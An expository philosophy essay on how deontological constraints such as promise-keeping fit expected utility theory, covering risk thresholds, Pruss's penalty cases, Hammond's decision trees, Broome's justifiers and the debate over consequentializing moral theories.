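An infinite penalty also violates Continuity, which requires that if one option is ranked between two others, some gamble between those two is exactly as good as it. Let A be going and getting back in time, B staying at home and keeping the promise, and C going and breaking it. Any gamble between A and C with a positive chance of C has an expected utility of minus infinity, so it is worse than B. The only one with no chance of C is A, which is better than B. No such gamble is exactly as good as B, so von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not apply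 to Abe.

Continuity requires a person to accept some chance of anything, however terrible, in return for a modest improvement. Lazar allows that deontologists might plausibly reject it. Tenenbaum thinks it also conflicts with more moderate views. Suppose you may impose trivial risks on bystanders in self-defence but may not seriously endanger them. A bystander is running into your line of fire, so you may not shoot your attacker. You then notice that aiming a millimetre to the east would make you very slightly less likely to hit the bystander. Tenenbaum finds it plausible that such a small difference never makes an impermissible shot permissible, whereas Continuity implies that at some point it does.

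One could reply that the sharp boundary comes from modelling a vague rule with exact numbers. Tenenbaum's principle also needs a way to block the argument that, if no small step ever matters, any risk is permissible. He admits this, and aims only to show that one can take risk seriously without accepting Continuity.

### Lexical priority and negligible risks

The pairs of numbers from the last section, which put breaches first and welfare second, avoid the tie between the doctor's drugs. We take the expected value of each number separately. If a death scores (−1, 0), the drugs score (−0.2, 0), (−0.01, 0) and a pair whose first number is almost zero, so the safest drug ranks highest.

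But Abe still can't take the train. If staying at home carries no risk of a breach, it scores (0, 0), while going scores (−p, 10), so staying ranks higher whenever p is above zero. Smith gives the example of driving to a pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend with a headache. If no number of headaches can outweigh a death, and the drive has a tiny chance of killing someone, the friend must go without. The welfare column matters only when options carry exactly the same risk of a breach, which almost never happens.

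Chad Lee-Stronach proposed in 2018 leaving out any outcome whose probability falls below a threshold. If the threshold is one in a million and Abe's train is less likely than that to break down, going scores (0, 10) and he may go. As Smith reports, Lee-Stronach lets the threshold vary with the moral stakes and the time available to decide. Smith would rather keep the unlikely outcomes in the model and tell the agent to disregard them when she calculates, because new evidence may make one of them likely enough to matter.

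Both versions depend on how finely we divide the outcomes. Smith imagines a friend taking a pill at random from a heap of 10 million, of which 10 are lethal and the rest are painkillers. Suppose we ignore risks below one in 5 million. If "the friend takes a lethal pill" is one outcome, its probability is one in a million and we must count it. If we treat each lethal pill as a separate outcome, each has a probability of one in 10 million and we may ignore them all. Lazar makes the same objection with a firefighter who may disregard states less likely than 1%. She can divide "the weather turns" into so many wind speeds and temperatures that each falls below that limit. Ordinary expected utility doesn't have this problem, since splitting an outcome into parts leaves the sum unchanged.

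Smith solves this by classifying a risk as negligible when its occurrence would be sufficiently abnormal, rather than sufficiently improbable. This keeps lexical priority, but Abe now needs vectors in place of utilities and a second measure of risk alongside probability. He is no longer maximising expected utility in the sense of the first section.

### Probability thresholds and the two skiers

Instead of ignoring improbable outcomes, one can build the threshold into the constraint, so that it forbids an act only if the probability of a breach is above some limit. This seems a natural compromise because, as Tenenbaum notes, no act would be permissible if any risk of a breach made it wrong, and every act would be permissible if a breach had to be certain to make it wrong.

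In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), Frank Jackson and Michael Smith argue against the compromise. A skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and we can save them only by shooting him. We may shoot him in their defence if he means to kill them, but if he doesn't, he is innocent and the constraint forbids us to kill him. We can't be sure which is true. If the limit is a 5% chance that he is innocent, and the chance is 4%, the compromise permits us to shoot.

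Now add a second skier, who threatens ten other people on another slope, and suppose that he too has a 4% chance of being innocent, independently of the first. We may shoot him as well. But the probability that at least one of the two is innocent is

1 − 0.96 × 0.96 = 0.0784,

or 7.84%, which is above the limit. So we may shoot each skier but may not shoot both. Someone who shoots one and then the other has done nothing forbidden at either step, yet has done something forbidden overall. With more skiers the conflict gets worse, and after seventeen shots it is more likely than not that we have killed an innocent person.

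A finite penalty avoids the conflict. Each shot lowers expected utility by 4% of the penalty, and two shots lower it by 8%. If saving ten people outweighs the first loss, saving twenty outweighs the second. This is an advantage of expected utility over thresholds, but someone who adopted a threshold because she rejects such trade-offs can't use it.

Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied to Jackson and Smith in 2008. Tenenbaum explains that their reply applies to versions of deontology on which constraints come from the claims of particular people. Each skier has a claim that we not kill him if he is innocent, and we meet it by being "morally certain" that he is not, which Aboodi, Borer and Enoch treat as a probability threshold. No further person, the first-skier-or-second-skier, has a claim against us, so the 7.84% figure is irrelevant and we may shoot both.

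This reply fits some of what people believe about institutions. Any system of criminal punishment will almost certainly convict an innocent person eventually, and most people do not think that this alone makes it wrong to have such a system. But they would think it wrong to punish a particular person who was almost certainly innocent, even if that somehow reduced the number of wrongful convictions.

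Tenenbaum objects that Aboodi, Borer and Enoch's view permits too much. He imagines that driving his car to a shop will release a virus to which exactly one person in the world is vulnerable at any moment. The virus moves so fast that it is virtually certain to kill a vulnerable person within the hour, but each individual's chance of being the victim is about one in seven billion. Nobody has a claim against so small a risk, so on their view he may make the drive to buy new running shoes, which is hard to accept. It is also unclear how their view limits someone who repeatedly imposes a tiny risk on the same person.

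Tenenbaum's own answer is that a series of acts can be a further act with its own moral status. For example, a man brings his dog to work, knowing that one of his colleagues, though not which one, has an allergy that would endanger her only if she were stuck in the lift with the dog. The risk is tiny, so it is permissible for him to take it. He then gets a job operating the lift. Each trip is as safe as before, but he should not now keep the dog with him all day, every day.

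This means accepting the pattern that Jackson and Smith thought absurd, in which each act is permissible but the whole series is not. That is plausible for the lift operator, who can adopt a policy about his dog. For the skiers, the theory still needs a principle for deciding whether two shots make up one act. Lazar also thinks that deontologists need an account of choice over time. He and Lee-Stronach have argued that whether to judge each step alone or the whole campaign can depend on whether the campaign is justified overall and requires that step.

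### How large a penalty can be

Since the alternatives are so awkward, one may prefer a finite penalty that is too large for any realistic gain to outweigh. The philosopher Alexander Pruss argued against this in a 2022 blog post. Suppose you should not violate a certain constraint even to save a million lives. The penalty must then exceed the disvalue of a million deaths. Now suppose you can save ten thousand people by an act that a few morally sensitive people believe a constraint forbids, and you give them a 1% chance of being right. One per cent of the penalty outweighs ten thousand deaths, so you must let the ten thousand die. Pruss finds this very implausible. Refusing is understandable when an act is clearly forbidden, but not when there is only a 1% chance that it is.

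To avoid relying on the assumption that ten thousand deaths are a hundredth as bad as a million, Pruss offers a second case. A bomb has a 1% chance of working, and if it works it will kill a million people. You can disarm it only by doing something that has an independent 1% chance of violating the constraint. It seems you should disarm it, but the penalty again makes doing so wrong.

This version is hard to escape, because it hardly depends on multiplication. Suppose the violation is worse than a million deaths. Disarming the bomb then carries a 1% chance of the violation, while leaving it alone carries a 1% chance of the million deaths, which is the better result. Tarsney discusses a principle he considers extremely modest, that one should prefer a given probability of a better result to the same probability of a worse one, other things being equal. This principle too implies that you should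 leave the bomb alone. Anyone who shares Pruss's judgement about the bomb must therefore reject even this principle or deny that an unlikely violation, if it happens, is as bad as a knowing one.

Pruss himself suggests something like the denial. He guesses that knowingly violating a constraint is so bad because the agent sets her will against something good, such as an innocent person's life, and that someone who runs a small risk does not do this. Lazar reaches a similar view by arguing that breaching some duties is objectively worse the more likely the breach was when the agent acted, because taking a bigger risk with someone shows him more disrespect. For example, when a soldier kills an innocent person, the killing is more wrongful if it was likely that the victim was innocent.

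We can build this into Abe's utility function by making the penalty for a breach 30 times its probability, instead of always 30. Going then scores 10 − 30p², so he may go if p is below about 58%, rather than below one third. A 50% risk now counts a quarter as much as a certain breach. In Pruss's cases, too, the penalty for an unlikely violation could be small enough that you may save the ten thousand and disarm the bomb.

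The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes domination by improbable considerations with very high stakes as a problem for consequentialists and non-consequentialists alike. But consequentialists face this problem only when some possible outcome is extremely good or bad. A theory with a penalty large enough to make a constraint nearly absolute can face it whenever someone might break a promise.

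### Decision theory as a tool for deontologists

Lazar wants deontologists to use expected utility all the same, since nearly all moral decisions involve uncertainty and deontologists have no systematic theory of it. He described his interest in consequentializing as "purely instrumental" in a 2017 passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the topic. One takes a theory's verdicts for cases where the agent knows all the facts, builds a ranking of outcomes that reproduces them, and applies decision theory to the ranking to get verdicts for cases where she doesn't. The entry calls this the pragmatic argument for consequentializing. It also cites Mark Colyvan, Damian Cox and Katie Steele, who used decision theory in a similar way in 2010. On their approach, the ranking can represent a theory's verdicts accurately even if it misrepresents the theory's reasons for them.

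Lazar complains that Colyvan and his colleagues assume the standard theory without defending it. The usual defences do not suit a deontologist. One is that maximising expected utility gives the best results in the long run, but a constraint does not tell Abe to minimise broken promises in the long run. Representation theorems are little better, because deontologists may reject several of the axioms. Lazar therefore keeps only two parts of the theory:

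- **Ranking:** we can compare how strongly reasons support the possible outcomes of an act, on one or more dimensions.
- **Linear Discounting:** we should discount each outcome's level of support in proportion to its probability.

In support of Linear Discounting, Oddie and Milne hold that an extra 1% chance of an outcome should matter equally whether it raises the probability from 10% to 11% or from 90% to 91%. Lazar agrees with the conclusion but calls this "table-thumping". He argues instead that probabilities represent our evidence and utilities represent what matters, so if a risk seems to deserve more or less than its proportionate weight for moral reasons, as when it shows disrespect, we should change the utility, not the probability.

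Ranking excludes the view that some reasons cannot be compared. Suppose that the wrong of killing an innocent person were incomparable with the beauty of a national park. Lazar argues that even a tiny risk of killing someone would then be incomparable with saving the park. If the tiny risk were less important than the park, we could raise it until the two were roughly equal, and killing would then be comparable with the park. Since almost any act might kill someone, we could hardly ever choose rationally. The argument is forceful, but it assumes that some level of risk is roughly as important as the park. Someone who rejects Continuity can hold that small risks matter less than the park and that large ones are incomparable with it.

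Lazar wants to use decision theory as a tool, but he drops the rule that one must maximise because it does not fit his moral views. He thinks you may divert a runaway trolley onto two people to save ten, and may save your son rather than ten strangers, but may not divert a trolley onto two people to save your son. If saving your son outweighed saving the ten on a single scale, and saving the ten outweighed killing the two, then saving your son would outweigh killing the two, and the last act would be permissible. He therefore distinguishes reasons that justify an act from reasons that require it. On one rule he proposes, an act is permissible if no alternative is better in expectation, or if every better alternative would require an unreasonable sacrifice from the agent or is better only because it benefits her.

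### Risk as a change in the act

Tenenbaum thinks that deontologists should not start from utilities and probabilities. In his view, moral rules apply to intentional acts, and one can usually do something intentionally only if one knows that one can do it. Uncertainty therefore changes which acts are open to the agent. He imagines that he has promised his wife to do something and has forgotten what. He is slightly more likely to have promised to buy yogurt than to do anything else, so buying yogurt maximises "expected promise keeping". But he does not seem to have a duty to buy yogurt. The promise requires him to find out what he promised. If he can't, he can no longer keep it intentionally, though he may owe his wife an apology.

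On this view, risky acts have their own rules. One might forbid endangering people except to secure a very significant good, while another permits trivial risks for small goods. Tenenbaum denies that "endangering" just means imposing a risk within a certain range of probabilities. In his example, he is a bad driver and a much worse shot, so he might be more likely to kill a man by driving him home than by firing a few shots at him from ten metres away, but only the shooting counts as endangering him.

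A case about a llama is harder for Tenenbaum to explain. Suppose he charges children to pet a llama that he knows does not spit. He then learns that one girl would be in agony for the rest of her life if it spat on her. It now seems wrong to let her pet it, although the probability of spitting is the same as before. A view that multiplies a penalty by a probability easily explains this, since the penalty has gone up. Tenenbaum suggests that when the stakes rise he no longer knows that the llama won't spit, but he admits that he cannot settle whether knowledge depends on the stakes in this way. A deontologist who accepts his account must also accept this disputed theory of knowledge or find another explanation.

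Still, Tenenbaum's account is a coherent way to hold a constraint, and it can give different answers from expected utility. Suppose someone agrees with Abe about every act that would certainly break a promise, including the exceptions for gains above 30, but follows Tenenbaum about risk. If the train has a 30% chance of breaking down, Abe's fixed penalty requires him to go. The other person asks whether going would be treating his friend carelessly, and may decide to stay. Their agreement about acts that would certainly break a promise does not settle which of them is right about risk. Expected utility with a fixed penalty gives Abe's answer, so it is not neutral between their moral views.

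We could restore neutrality by letting the penalty vary with the risk, the gain and the alternatives until it matched whatever the other person decides. Tenenbaum grants that some function will match almost any set of verdicts. But we would have to know what the other person should do about the train before we could write the function, and under the pragmatic argument, utility functions were supposed to help us find that out.

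## If the act is part of its outcome, does the theory still rule anything out?

If the penalty for a broken promise may vary with every detail of the case, some utility function will match almost any set of verdicts. We can even write a utility function for behaviour that follows no principle at all. Suppose Abe keeps some promises and breaks others without any pattern. For each situation s, let c(s) be whatever he does in it. We describe outcomes broadly, so that the outcome of doing act a in situation s includes the fact that he did a in s, and define

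u(a, s) = 1 if a = c(s), and u(a, s) = 0 otherwise.

Whatever Abe does has a utility of 1 and every alternative has a utility of 0, so he maximises utility in every situation. Uncertainty doesn't change this. If he goes to the other town, he has gone there whether or not his train breaks down, so every possible outcome of going has the same utility, which is also the expected utility of going.

The triviality worry is that if outcomes may include anything, every possible pattern of behaviour, even a sleepwalker's, maximises some utility function. The claim that Abe maximises utility would then rule out nothing he might do, and he couldn't fail to follow advice to maximise it.

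We can't use the function to make decisions, because we have to know what Abe does before we can write it down. But formal consequentialism claims only that his choices can be represented as maximising expected utility, and this function does represent them that way. We can write a function like this for anyone, so the claim is true of everyone and we learn nothing about a person from it.

The claim becomes informative if we restrict the utility function in advance. Suppose Abe's utility must be the welfare he gains, minus a fixed penalty if he breaks a promise. If he then breaks one promise for a gain of 20 and keeps another when breaking it would have gained him 40, no penalty fits, because it would have to be at most 20 and at least 40. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz favours this general approach, which keeps the simple rule of maximising expected utility and puts the constraints on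 the utility function. He notes that Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, call this "utterly unpractical" for models of regret, and concedes that they may be right. Where the approach does work, the instruction to maximise rules out behaviour only because the utility function is constrained.

### How redescription removes a cycle

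The axioms of expected utility are themselves supposed to rule out some preferences. Transitivity, for example, forbids preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. *Preferences, Counterfactuals and Maximisation* (Beckmann 2005) discusses a cautious gambler whose preferences form this cycle. She has no idea how likely the three states are, and can choose among gambles that pay the following sums in dollars.

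| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 9 | 5 |
| C | 8 | 0 | 10 |

Her regret in a state is the most that any gamble on offer would have paid there, minus what her gamble pays. She chooses the gamble whose largest possible regret is smallest. Between A and B, the largest regrets are 4 and 8, so she takes A. Between B and C, they are 6 and 9, so she takes B. Between C and A, they are 5 and 6, so she takes C. No utility function on the three gambles fits these choices, because A's utility would have to be greater than itself.

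Now suppose we count "A when B was available" and "A when C was available" as different outcomes. We can then rank the outcomes like this:

A when B was available > B > C > A when C was available.

Utilities of 3, 2, 1 and 0 represent this ranking, so splitting one of the three options was enough to remove the cycle. The same method removes any cycle. It suits the gambler, who cares about the alternatives she turned down, but it would work just as well for someone who had lost track of her own preferences.

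Her later choices cannot show that the new ranking is wrong either. Nobody can offer her a choice between "A when only B was available" and "A when only C was available", because offering both would make both descriptions false. Transitivity still applies to the four outcomes, but it no longer rules out any of her choices among the gambles.

### Hammond's decision trees

The economist Peter Hammond tried to derive the axioms from the idea that only consequences matter. His 1988 paper, *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, concerns decision trees, which are diagrams that branch wherever the agent makes a choice or something happens by chance, with a consequence at the end of each branch. Hammond considers rules that say which options are acceptable at every choice point of every finite tree. A rule may accept several options but must always accept at least one. He imposes two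 main conditions:

- **Consequentialism:** if the same consequences are attainable in two trees, acceptable behaviour leads to the same consequences in both, however differently the trees are shaped.
- **Consistency:** at a later choice point, the rule accepts what it would accept if the rest of the tree were the whole problem.

These conditions rule out the gambler's cycle. Suppose all three gambles are on offer and her rule accepts A. Now consider a tree in which she either takes B at once or goes on to a choice between A and C. The same three gambles are attainable, so her rule must also allow her to end up with A here. But if she goes on, she chooses between A and C alone, and she takes C. So her rule can't accept A when all three are on offer. The same argument excludes B if the later choice is between B and A, and C if it is between C and B. Since the rule has to accept at least one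 gamble, nobody who meets Hammond's conditions has cyclical preferences.

The argument for Independence also compares two trees. Suppose an agent prefers gamble L to gamble M. In the first tree, she chooses between L and M if a coin lands heads, and receives a third gamble, N, if it lands tails. By Consistency, she takes L when she gets the choice. In the second tree, she chooses before the toss between "L if heads, N if tails" and "M if heads, N if tails". The same consequences are attainable in both trees, so she must choose the mixture containing L. Her preference for L over M therefore holds when we mix each with N, as Independence requires.

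According to *Rational Individual Choice and Consequentialism*, the University of Warwick's collection of Hammond's abstracts, behaviour that meets his conditions reveals a preference ordering that satisfies Independence, and if the behaviour is also continuous, it must maximise expected utility. Completeness follows almost automatically, because the rule has to accept at least one option from every pair. But if the rule accepts both, they count as equally good in the theorem. An agent who found friendship and knowledge incomparable, and picked between them arbitrarily, would look the same as one who valued them equally.

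Hammond counts everything that ought to affect a decision as part of its consequences, including regrets, sunk costs and the structure of the decision tree. He writes, "Behaviour is evaluated by its consequences and nothing else", so if regret is relevant, it must be among them. If regret were left out of the consequences, Consequentialism would require a gambler to ignore it, which is a controversial moral and psychological demand to place in an axiom. He leaves it to what he calls practical normative theory to determine what is relevant.

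This makes his principle easier to accept but weakens it. The argument against the cycle depends on A being the same consequence whether the gambler takes it from all three or from a later pair. If these count as different consequences, the two trees no longer have the same possible consequences, and Consequentialism does not apply to them. If the structure of the tree is always part of the consequence, no two trees of different shapes share any consequences, so every rule satisfies Consequentialism.

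Hammond's proofs also require that any consequence can be placed at the end of any branch. A consequence such as "A when B was the only alternative" cannot end a branch in a tree where C was also available. So the theorem constrains an agent only once something else has limited what counts as a consequence.

### Levi's objection

Hammond's principle treats a series of choices as equivalent to a single choice among complete plans. The philosopher Isaac Levi rejected this equivalence in *Consequentialism and sequential choice* (1991). He describes an agent whose two initial options each lead to a further choice. Suppose that going left leads to a choice between 1 and 2, and going right to a choice between 3 and 4. She can't choose 1 at the first stage. If she expects that she would choose 2 after going left, then going left will bring about 2. She may care only about consequences and still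 regard 1 as unavailable, although she could have chosen it if all four had been offered at the start.

The gambler is in a similar position. If she chooses from all three gambles at once, the largest regrets are 6 for A, 8 for B and 9 for C, so she takes A. If she must either take B now or choose between A and C later, she foresees that she would take C, so she compares B with C and takes B. Hammond's principle forbids her from choosing differently in the two trees, because A was attainable in both. On Levi's view, evaluating acts by their consequences does not commit her to treating the trees alike.

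There is a good objection to the claim that Hammond's principle merely spells out what consequentialism means. *Consequentialism in dynamic games* gives the more usual definition in decision theory, that a person evaluates an act solely by the consequences that particular act may have. This definition does not require her to reach the same outcome through every sequence of choices. Hammond's principle adds a demand for coherence over time, which a consequentialist might accept for other reasons.

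Beckmann shows that the gambler can keep her rule without rejecting Hammond's principle. If she includes the forgone alternatives in her outcomes, the two trees lead to different outcomes, so the principle permits her to choose differently in them. The gambler and Levi would then disagree about a principle that never applies to her choices.

### Sen's comprehensive outcomes

Amartya Sen gave a reason for including the choice itself that does not depend on regret. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), he distinguishes a *culmination outcome*, which is only the final result, from a *comprehensive outcome*, which also includes the process of choice and who did the choosing. Suppose you arrive at a garden party and spot the most comfortable chair. You would be delighted if the host insisted that you take it, but you would not rush to take it yourself. Everyone ends up in the same chairs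 either way, so the culmination outcome is the same, but the comprehensive outcomes differ because in one of them you grabbed the best chair.

In another of Sen's examples, the choice depends on the menu, the set of available options. A guest goes without rather than take the last apple from the bowl, but she would have taken one if there had been two. A ranking of her final results would have to put having an apple below having nothing in the first case and above it in the second. If we rank comprehensive outcomes instead, "took the last apple" can come below "had nothing", and "took an apple and left one" can come above it.

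One could explain the guest's choice by its effects, since taking the last apple might deprive someone else. But she might still decline it if she knew that nobody else wanted it, because she thinks taking the last one is greedy. Her ranking would then depend on a feature of the act, as Abe's does.

Sen also points out that people may have to choose before they have finished judging their options, so their preferences can be incomplete when they choose. He thinks maximisation can accommodate both this and concern for the process, but that the regularities standard models assume in people's choices need substantial revision. He therefore does not use comprehensive outcomes to show that the usual axioms are correct.

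The philosopher Daniel Hausman is less comfortable with including the process. Beckmann reports Hausman's view that applying game theory, the theory of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, requires assuming by default that people rank acts by their culmination outcomes. Without that assumption, he says, the theory is "consequentialist only in form". He worries, among other things, that a theorist may derive people's ranking of acts from a ranking of outcomes that was itself derived from their ranking of acts. For example, if we rank "took the last apple" low only because the guest already thinks it greedy to take the last apple, the utility function describes her choice correctly but does not explain it.

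### Broome's justifiers

John Broome proposed a limit on redescription in *Weighing Goods* (1991). As Beckmann explains it, Broome's principle is that we should treat two outcomes as different if and only if they differ in a way that could justify preferring one to the other. Broome calls such differences justifiers.

His example is Maurice, who would rather stay at home than visit Rome, would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, and would rather go mountaineering than stay at home. Maurice explains that staying at home is cowardly if he could have gone mountaineering, but not if he could have gone to Rome. His ranking is then

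home instead of Rome > Rome > mountaineering > home instead of mountaineering,

which contains no cycle. Broome's principle permits this only if cowardice makes it rational to prefer one way of staying at home to the other. If it does not, Maurice must be indifferent between them, the two ends of the ranking meet, and the cycle returns.

Since no choice can reveal how Maurice ranks the two ways of staying at home, we have to ask whether his reason is a good one. Broome uses this point against a view he calls moderate Humeanism, on which rationality requires only that a person's preferences be consistent. He argues that consistency alone rules out nothing, because we cannot find Maurice's preferences inconsistent without first judging which preferences are reasonable.

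The principle rules out the utility function that fits any behaviour. Suppose Abe keeps a promise on Monday and breaks an exactly similar one on Tuesday. The only difference may be the day, which gives him no reason to prefer breaking a promise on one day to breaking it on the other, so the two breaches must have the same utility. The principle still allows his constraint against breaking promises, because most people think having broken a promise is a good reason to rank an outcome lower. Someone who thought only welfare could justify a preference would have to treat "broke his promise and gained nothing" and "kept his promise and gained nothing" as the same outcome, and so could not use the constraint to explain why Abe turned down the venture.

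How much the theory rules out now depends on a prior view about reasons, which expected-utility theory does not supply. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, examine redescription in Sen's cases and in the Allais and Ellsberg paradoxes, two well-known sets of choices that seem reasonable but violate the axioms. They find that redescription tends to make the axioms trivial, and that principles like Broome's do not solve this problem. This seems too harsh on Broome if the worry is only that nothing is ruled out, since his principle rules out Abe's arbitrary preference for breaking promises on Tuesdays. But two people who apply the same axioms to the same choices may still disagree about whether those choices are rational, because they hold different views about reasons.

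Beckmann considers a stricter rule that also disqualifies any reason that would lead to cyclical choices. This would stop the gambler from citing regret, but it would make Transitivity true by stipulation, so we could no longer use the axiom to test whether someone's preferences are rational. He admits the rule would be very hard to defend.

### Verbeek's argument from fairness

In *Consequentialism, rationality and the relevant description of outcomes* (2001), Bruno Verbeek argues that Broome's remedy conflicts with consequentialism itself. He discusses a mother with one indivisible treat and two children, Jane and Peter. She does not mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than simply give it to either. The economist Peter Diamond introduced an example of this kind in 1967 as a problem for expected-utility theory.

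Her preference violates Independence if the outcomes are just "Jane gets the treat" and "Peter gets the treat". She is indifferent between these, so under Independence she should not mind if Peter replaces Jane in the coin toss. But then Peter is certain to get the treat, which she likes less than the original toss. The obvious remedy is to count "Jane gets the treat by a fair toss" as a separate outcome. Broome's principle allows this, because fairness can justify a preference.

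Verbeek then supposes that Peter gets the treat if the coin lands heads, but that the mother can choose again between Jane and Peter if it lands tails. If we leave fairness out of the outcomes, this decision tree offers the same results as the original choice. "Toss, and give it to Jane if tails" corresponds to the coin toss, and "toss, and give it to Peter anyway" corresponds to giving it to Peter.

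Once the coin lands tails, Hammond's Consistency condition implies that the mother should treat what remains as a fresh decision, in which she is indifferent between the children. She may therefore give the treat to Peter. But if she is free to do this, Peter might have received it however the coin landed, and the toss was not fair. The toss is fair only if she will abide by the result, and her reason for abiding by it is something that has already happened.

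Verbeek concludes that consequentialism is incompatible with describing outcomes in terms of fairness. He regards the conditions that produce this conflict as central to consequentialism. He rejects them as requirements of rationality because they exclude fairness, guilt, disappointment and regret from deliberation.

Beckmann replies that Verbeek compares the trees before he has finished describing the outcomes. Once fairness is included, "toss, and give it to Peter anyway" no longer matches giving the treat to Peter without a toss, since Verbeek himself labels Peter's win on heads as fair. The two trees have different outcomes, so Hammond's principle does not require the mother to act the same way in both. Beckmann adds that if she can overrule the coin, it may make no sense to call the result fair.

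The reply removes the contradiction. However, Hammond derived Independence by comparing trees with the same attainable consequences, and each distinction of this kind leaves fewer trees to compare. The mother's preference for a coin toss no longer conflicts with his principle because the principle no longer applies to it. We can therefore avoid Verbeek's conclusion that consequentialism makes unacceptable demands on her, but only by accepting that it requires almost nothing of her in this case.

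### Constant acts in Savage's theory

Broad outcomes introduce many impossible acts into Savage's theory, even among its constant acts, which give the same consequence in every state. Savage needs constant acts to compare consequences. An agent prefers consequence x to consequence y if she prefers the act that gives x in every state to the act that gives y in every state.

A constant act gives the same consequence in every state. This works well for money, since we can imagine receiving $10 whatever the weather. But if the consequence is "I took the train, it ran normally, and I kept my promise", the constant act would have to give Abe this consequence even in the state where the train breaks down, which is impossible. Shortening the description to "having kept my promise" does not solve the problem, because that still can't be the consequence of an act that breaks the promise, and so can't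 be the consequence of every act.

When a consequence includes fairness, its constant act contradicts itself. The constant act for "Jane wins the treat in a fair toss" gives this consequence whether the coin lands heads or tails. But if Jane gets the treat either way, the toss was not fair. Beckmann describes a related act by which Peter gets the treat fairly if the coin lands heads and without a fair procedure if it lands tails. To rank this act, the mother would have to imagine that the lottery both took place and did not.

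The mathematician Robert Aumann raised difficulties about separating acts, states and consequences in a 1971 exchange of letters with Savage. Savage conceded them but still thought that one could usefully describe decisions in his terms. He wrote that doing so "seems to be an art for which I can give no prescription".

Some consequences cause trouble without including any feature of the act. In a 1999 paper whose abstract appears on the University of Warwick page, Hammond says that when there is a risk of death or serious injury, it makes no sense to assume the same consequences are available in every state. His solution uses decision trees with hypothetical probabilities for the states, and even hypothetical choices of those probabilities. He later proved a result for preferences he calls "prerational" that also allows the available consequences to differ between states. This helps with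 consequences that are impossible in some states, but an agent must still make sense of the hypothetical choices.

One could avoid the mother's impossible acts by treating the coin toss as a single outcome with its own utility. She could then prefer it to giving the treat to either child. But the value of the toss could no longer be calculated from its possible results, so expected-utility theory would give her no guidance about it. One could also exclude fairness from the descriptions of consequences, but Beckmann finds no justification for this beyond the convenience of the theory.

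### What Jeffrey's framework gives up

In Jeffrey's theory the agent ranks propositions, so the theory does not require constant acts. Abe can rank "I kept my promise" without imagining that he kept it by breaking it. The mother can rank "Jane wins the treat in a fair toss" without imagining that Jane wins whichever way the coin lands.

The drawbacks are that preferences determine probabilities less precisely, as Bolker's theorem showed, and that Jeffrey's formula treats an act as evidence. Beckmann illustrates the second with a prisoner's dilemma between twins who reason alike. Each must cooperate or defect, and neither can influence the other. Suppose the payoffs to one twin are as follows.

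| | The other twin cooperates | The other twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 4 | 1 |

Defecting gives a twin 1 more than cooperating, whatever the other twin does. But if each twin thinks there is a 90% chance that the other will do the same as she does, cooperating has a desirability of 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7, and defecting has one of 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3. Jeffrey's formula therefore ranks cooperating higher, although cooperating does not cause the other twin to cooperate. Some philosophers accept this result. Those who think that a rational agent should consider only what her act would cause regard it as a serious mistake, and Beckmann doubts for this reason that the theory is a satisfactory replacement for Savage's.

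This drawback does not affect Abe's decision about the train, since his going is no evidence that it will break down. But Jeffrey's theory does not prevent triviality either. "Abe does what he in fact does in this situation" is a proposition, and we can give it a desirability of 1 and every alternative a desirability of 0. To exclude that assignment, we still need either a limit, set in advance, on what Abe's utility may depend on, or Broome's judgements about which differences justify a preference.

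## Are two theories the same if they permit the same acts?

Abe keeps his promises because he gives a low rank to outcomes in which he breaks one. Suppose Dora keeps hers because she owes people what she has promised them, and she never ranks outcomes. We can build Abe's ranking from Dora's verdicts, so that the two agree about what anyone may do in any situation. It is then unclear whether they disagree about anything.

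James Dreier thinks they do not. He wrote in 1993 that "every moral view is consequentialist", and in 2011 he argued that a non-consequentialist theory and its consequentialist counterpart are one theory in two notations. Jennie Louise concluded in 2004 that we are all "under the consequentialist umbrella", and need only decide whether value is the same for everyone or relative to each person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on consequentializing sets out their reasoning, known as the assimilation argument, in three premises:

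1. Every plausible non-consequentialist theory has a consequentialist counterpart that gives the same verdicts in every possible situation.
2. Two theories that necessarily give the same verdicts are notational variants, meaning the same theory in different words.
3. If every plausible theory has a consequentialist notational variant, the distinction between consequentialist and non-consequentialist theories is unimportant.

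It follows that the distinction is empty.

Moral dilemmas already cast doubt on the claim that every theory has a consequentialist counterpart. Hurley (2022), in *The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?*, denies it even for Kantian ethics and Aristotelian virtue ethics. He argues that a ranking that omits features relevant to these theories gives different verdicts, while one that includes them is no longer a substantive version of consequentialism. Dreier could accept that such an inclusive ranking explains nothing, because he asks only for matching verdicts. His argument therefore depends mainly on whether matching verdicts make two theories the same.

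### Good outcomes and what we should choose

The Stanford Encyclopedia entry illustrates notational variants with temperature. If one person says that boiling water is at 100 degrees Celsius and another says that it is at 212 degrees Fahrenheit, they report the same fact. Dreier's own example comes from John Rawls, who held that equality in an act's outcome helps to make the act right but does not make the outcome good. Suppose someone else says that equality makes the outcome good, and so helps to make the act right. Equality helps to make the act right in both theories, so Dreier thinks these two people disagree only about where to use the word "good".

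To extend this to all moral theories, Dreier relies on a doubt that Philippa Foot raised in 1985. Foot thought we find utilitarianism hard to escape because it always seems a mistake to prefer the worse of two states of affairs. She tried to dispel this thought by arguing that we understand "the best outcome" only as the one a benevolent person would favour among those that justice permits us to bring about. Dreier takes from her the idea that our notion of a good outcome is "too weak and thin" to differ from our notion of what to choose. If he is right, Dora can't say that she should keep her promise although breaking it would have the better outcome, because calling an outcome "better" would only mean that she should choose it.

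Dreier calls this a hunch. In *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, S. A. Schroeder treats it as a challenge to say what else goodness could be. One possible answer is that we also use goodness to assess hopes, desires and regrets. Dora could keep her promise and still reasonably regret that nobody got the venture's gain. Schroeder prefers to argue that an outcome's goodness is only one thing that makes an act worth choosing.

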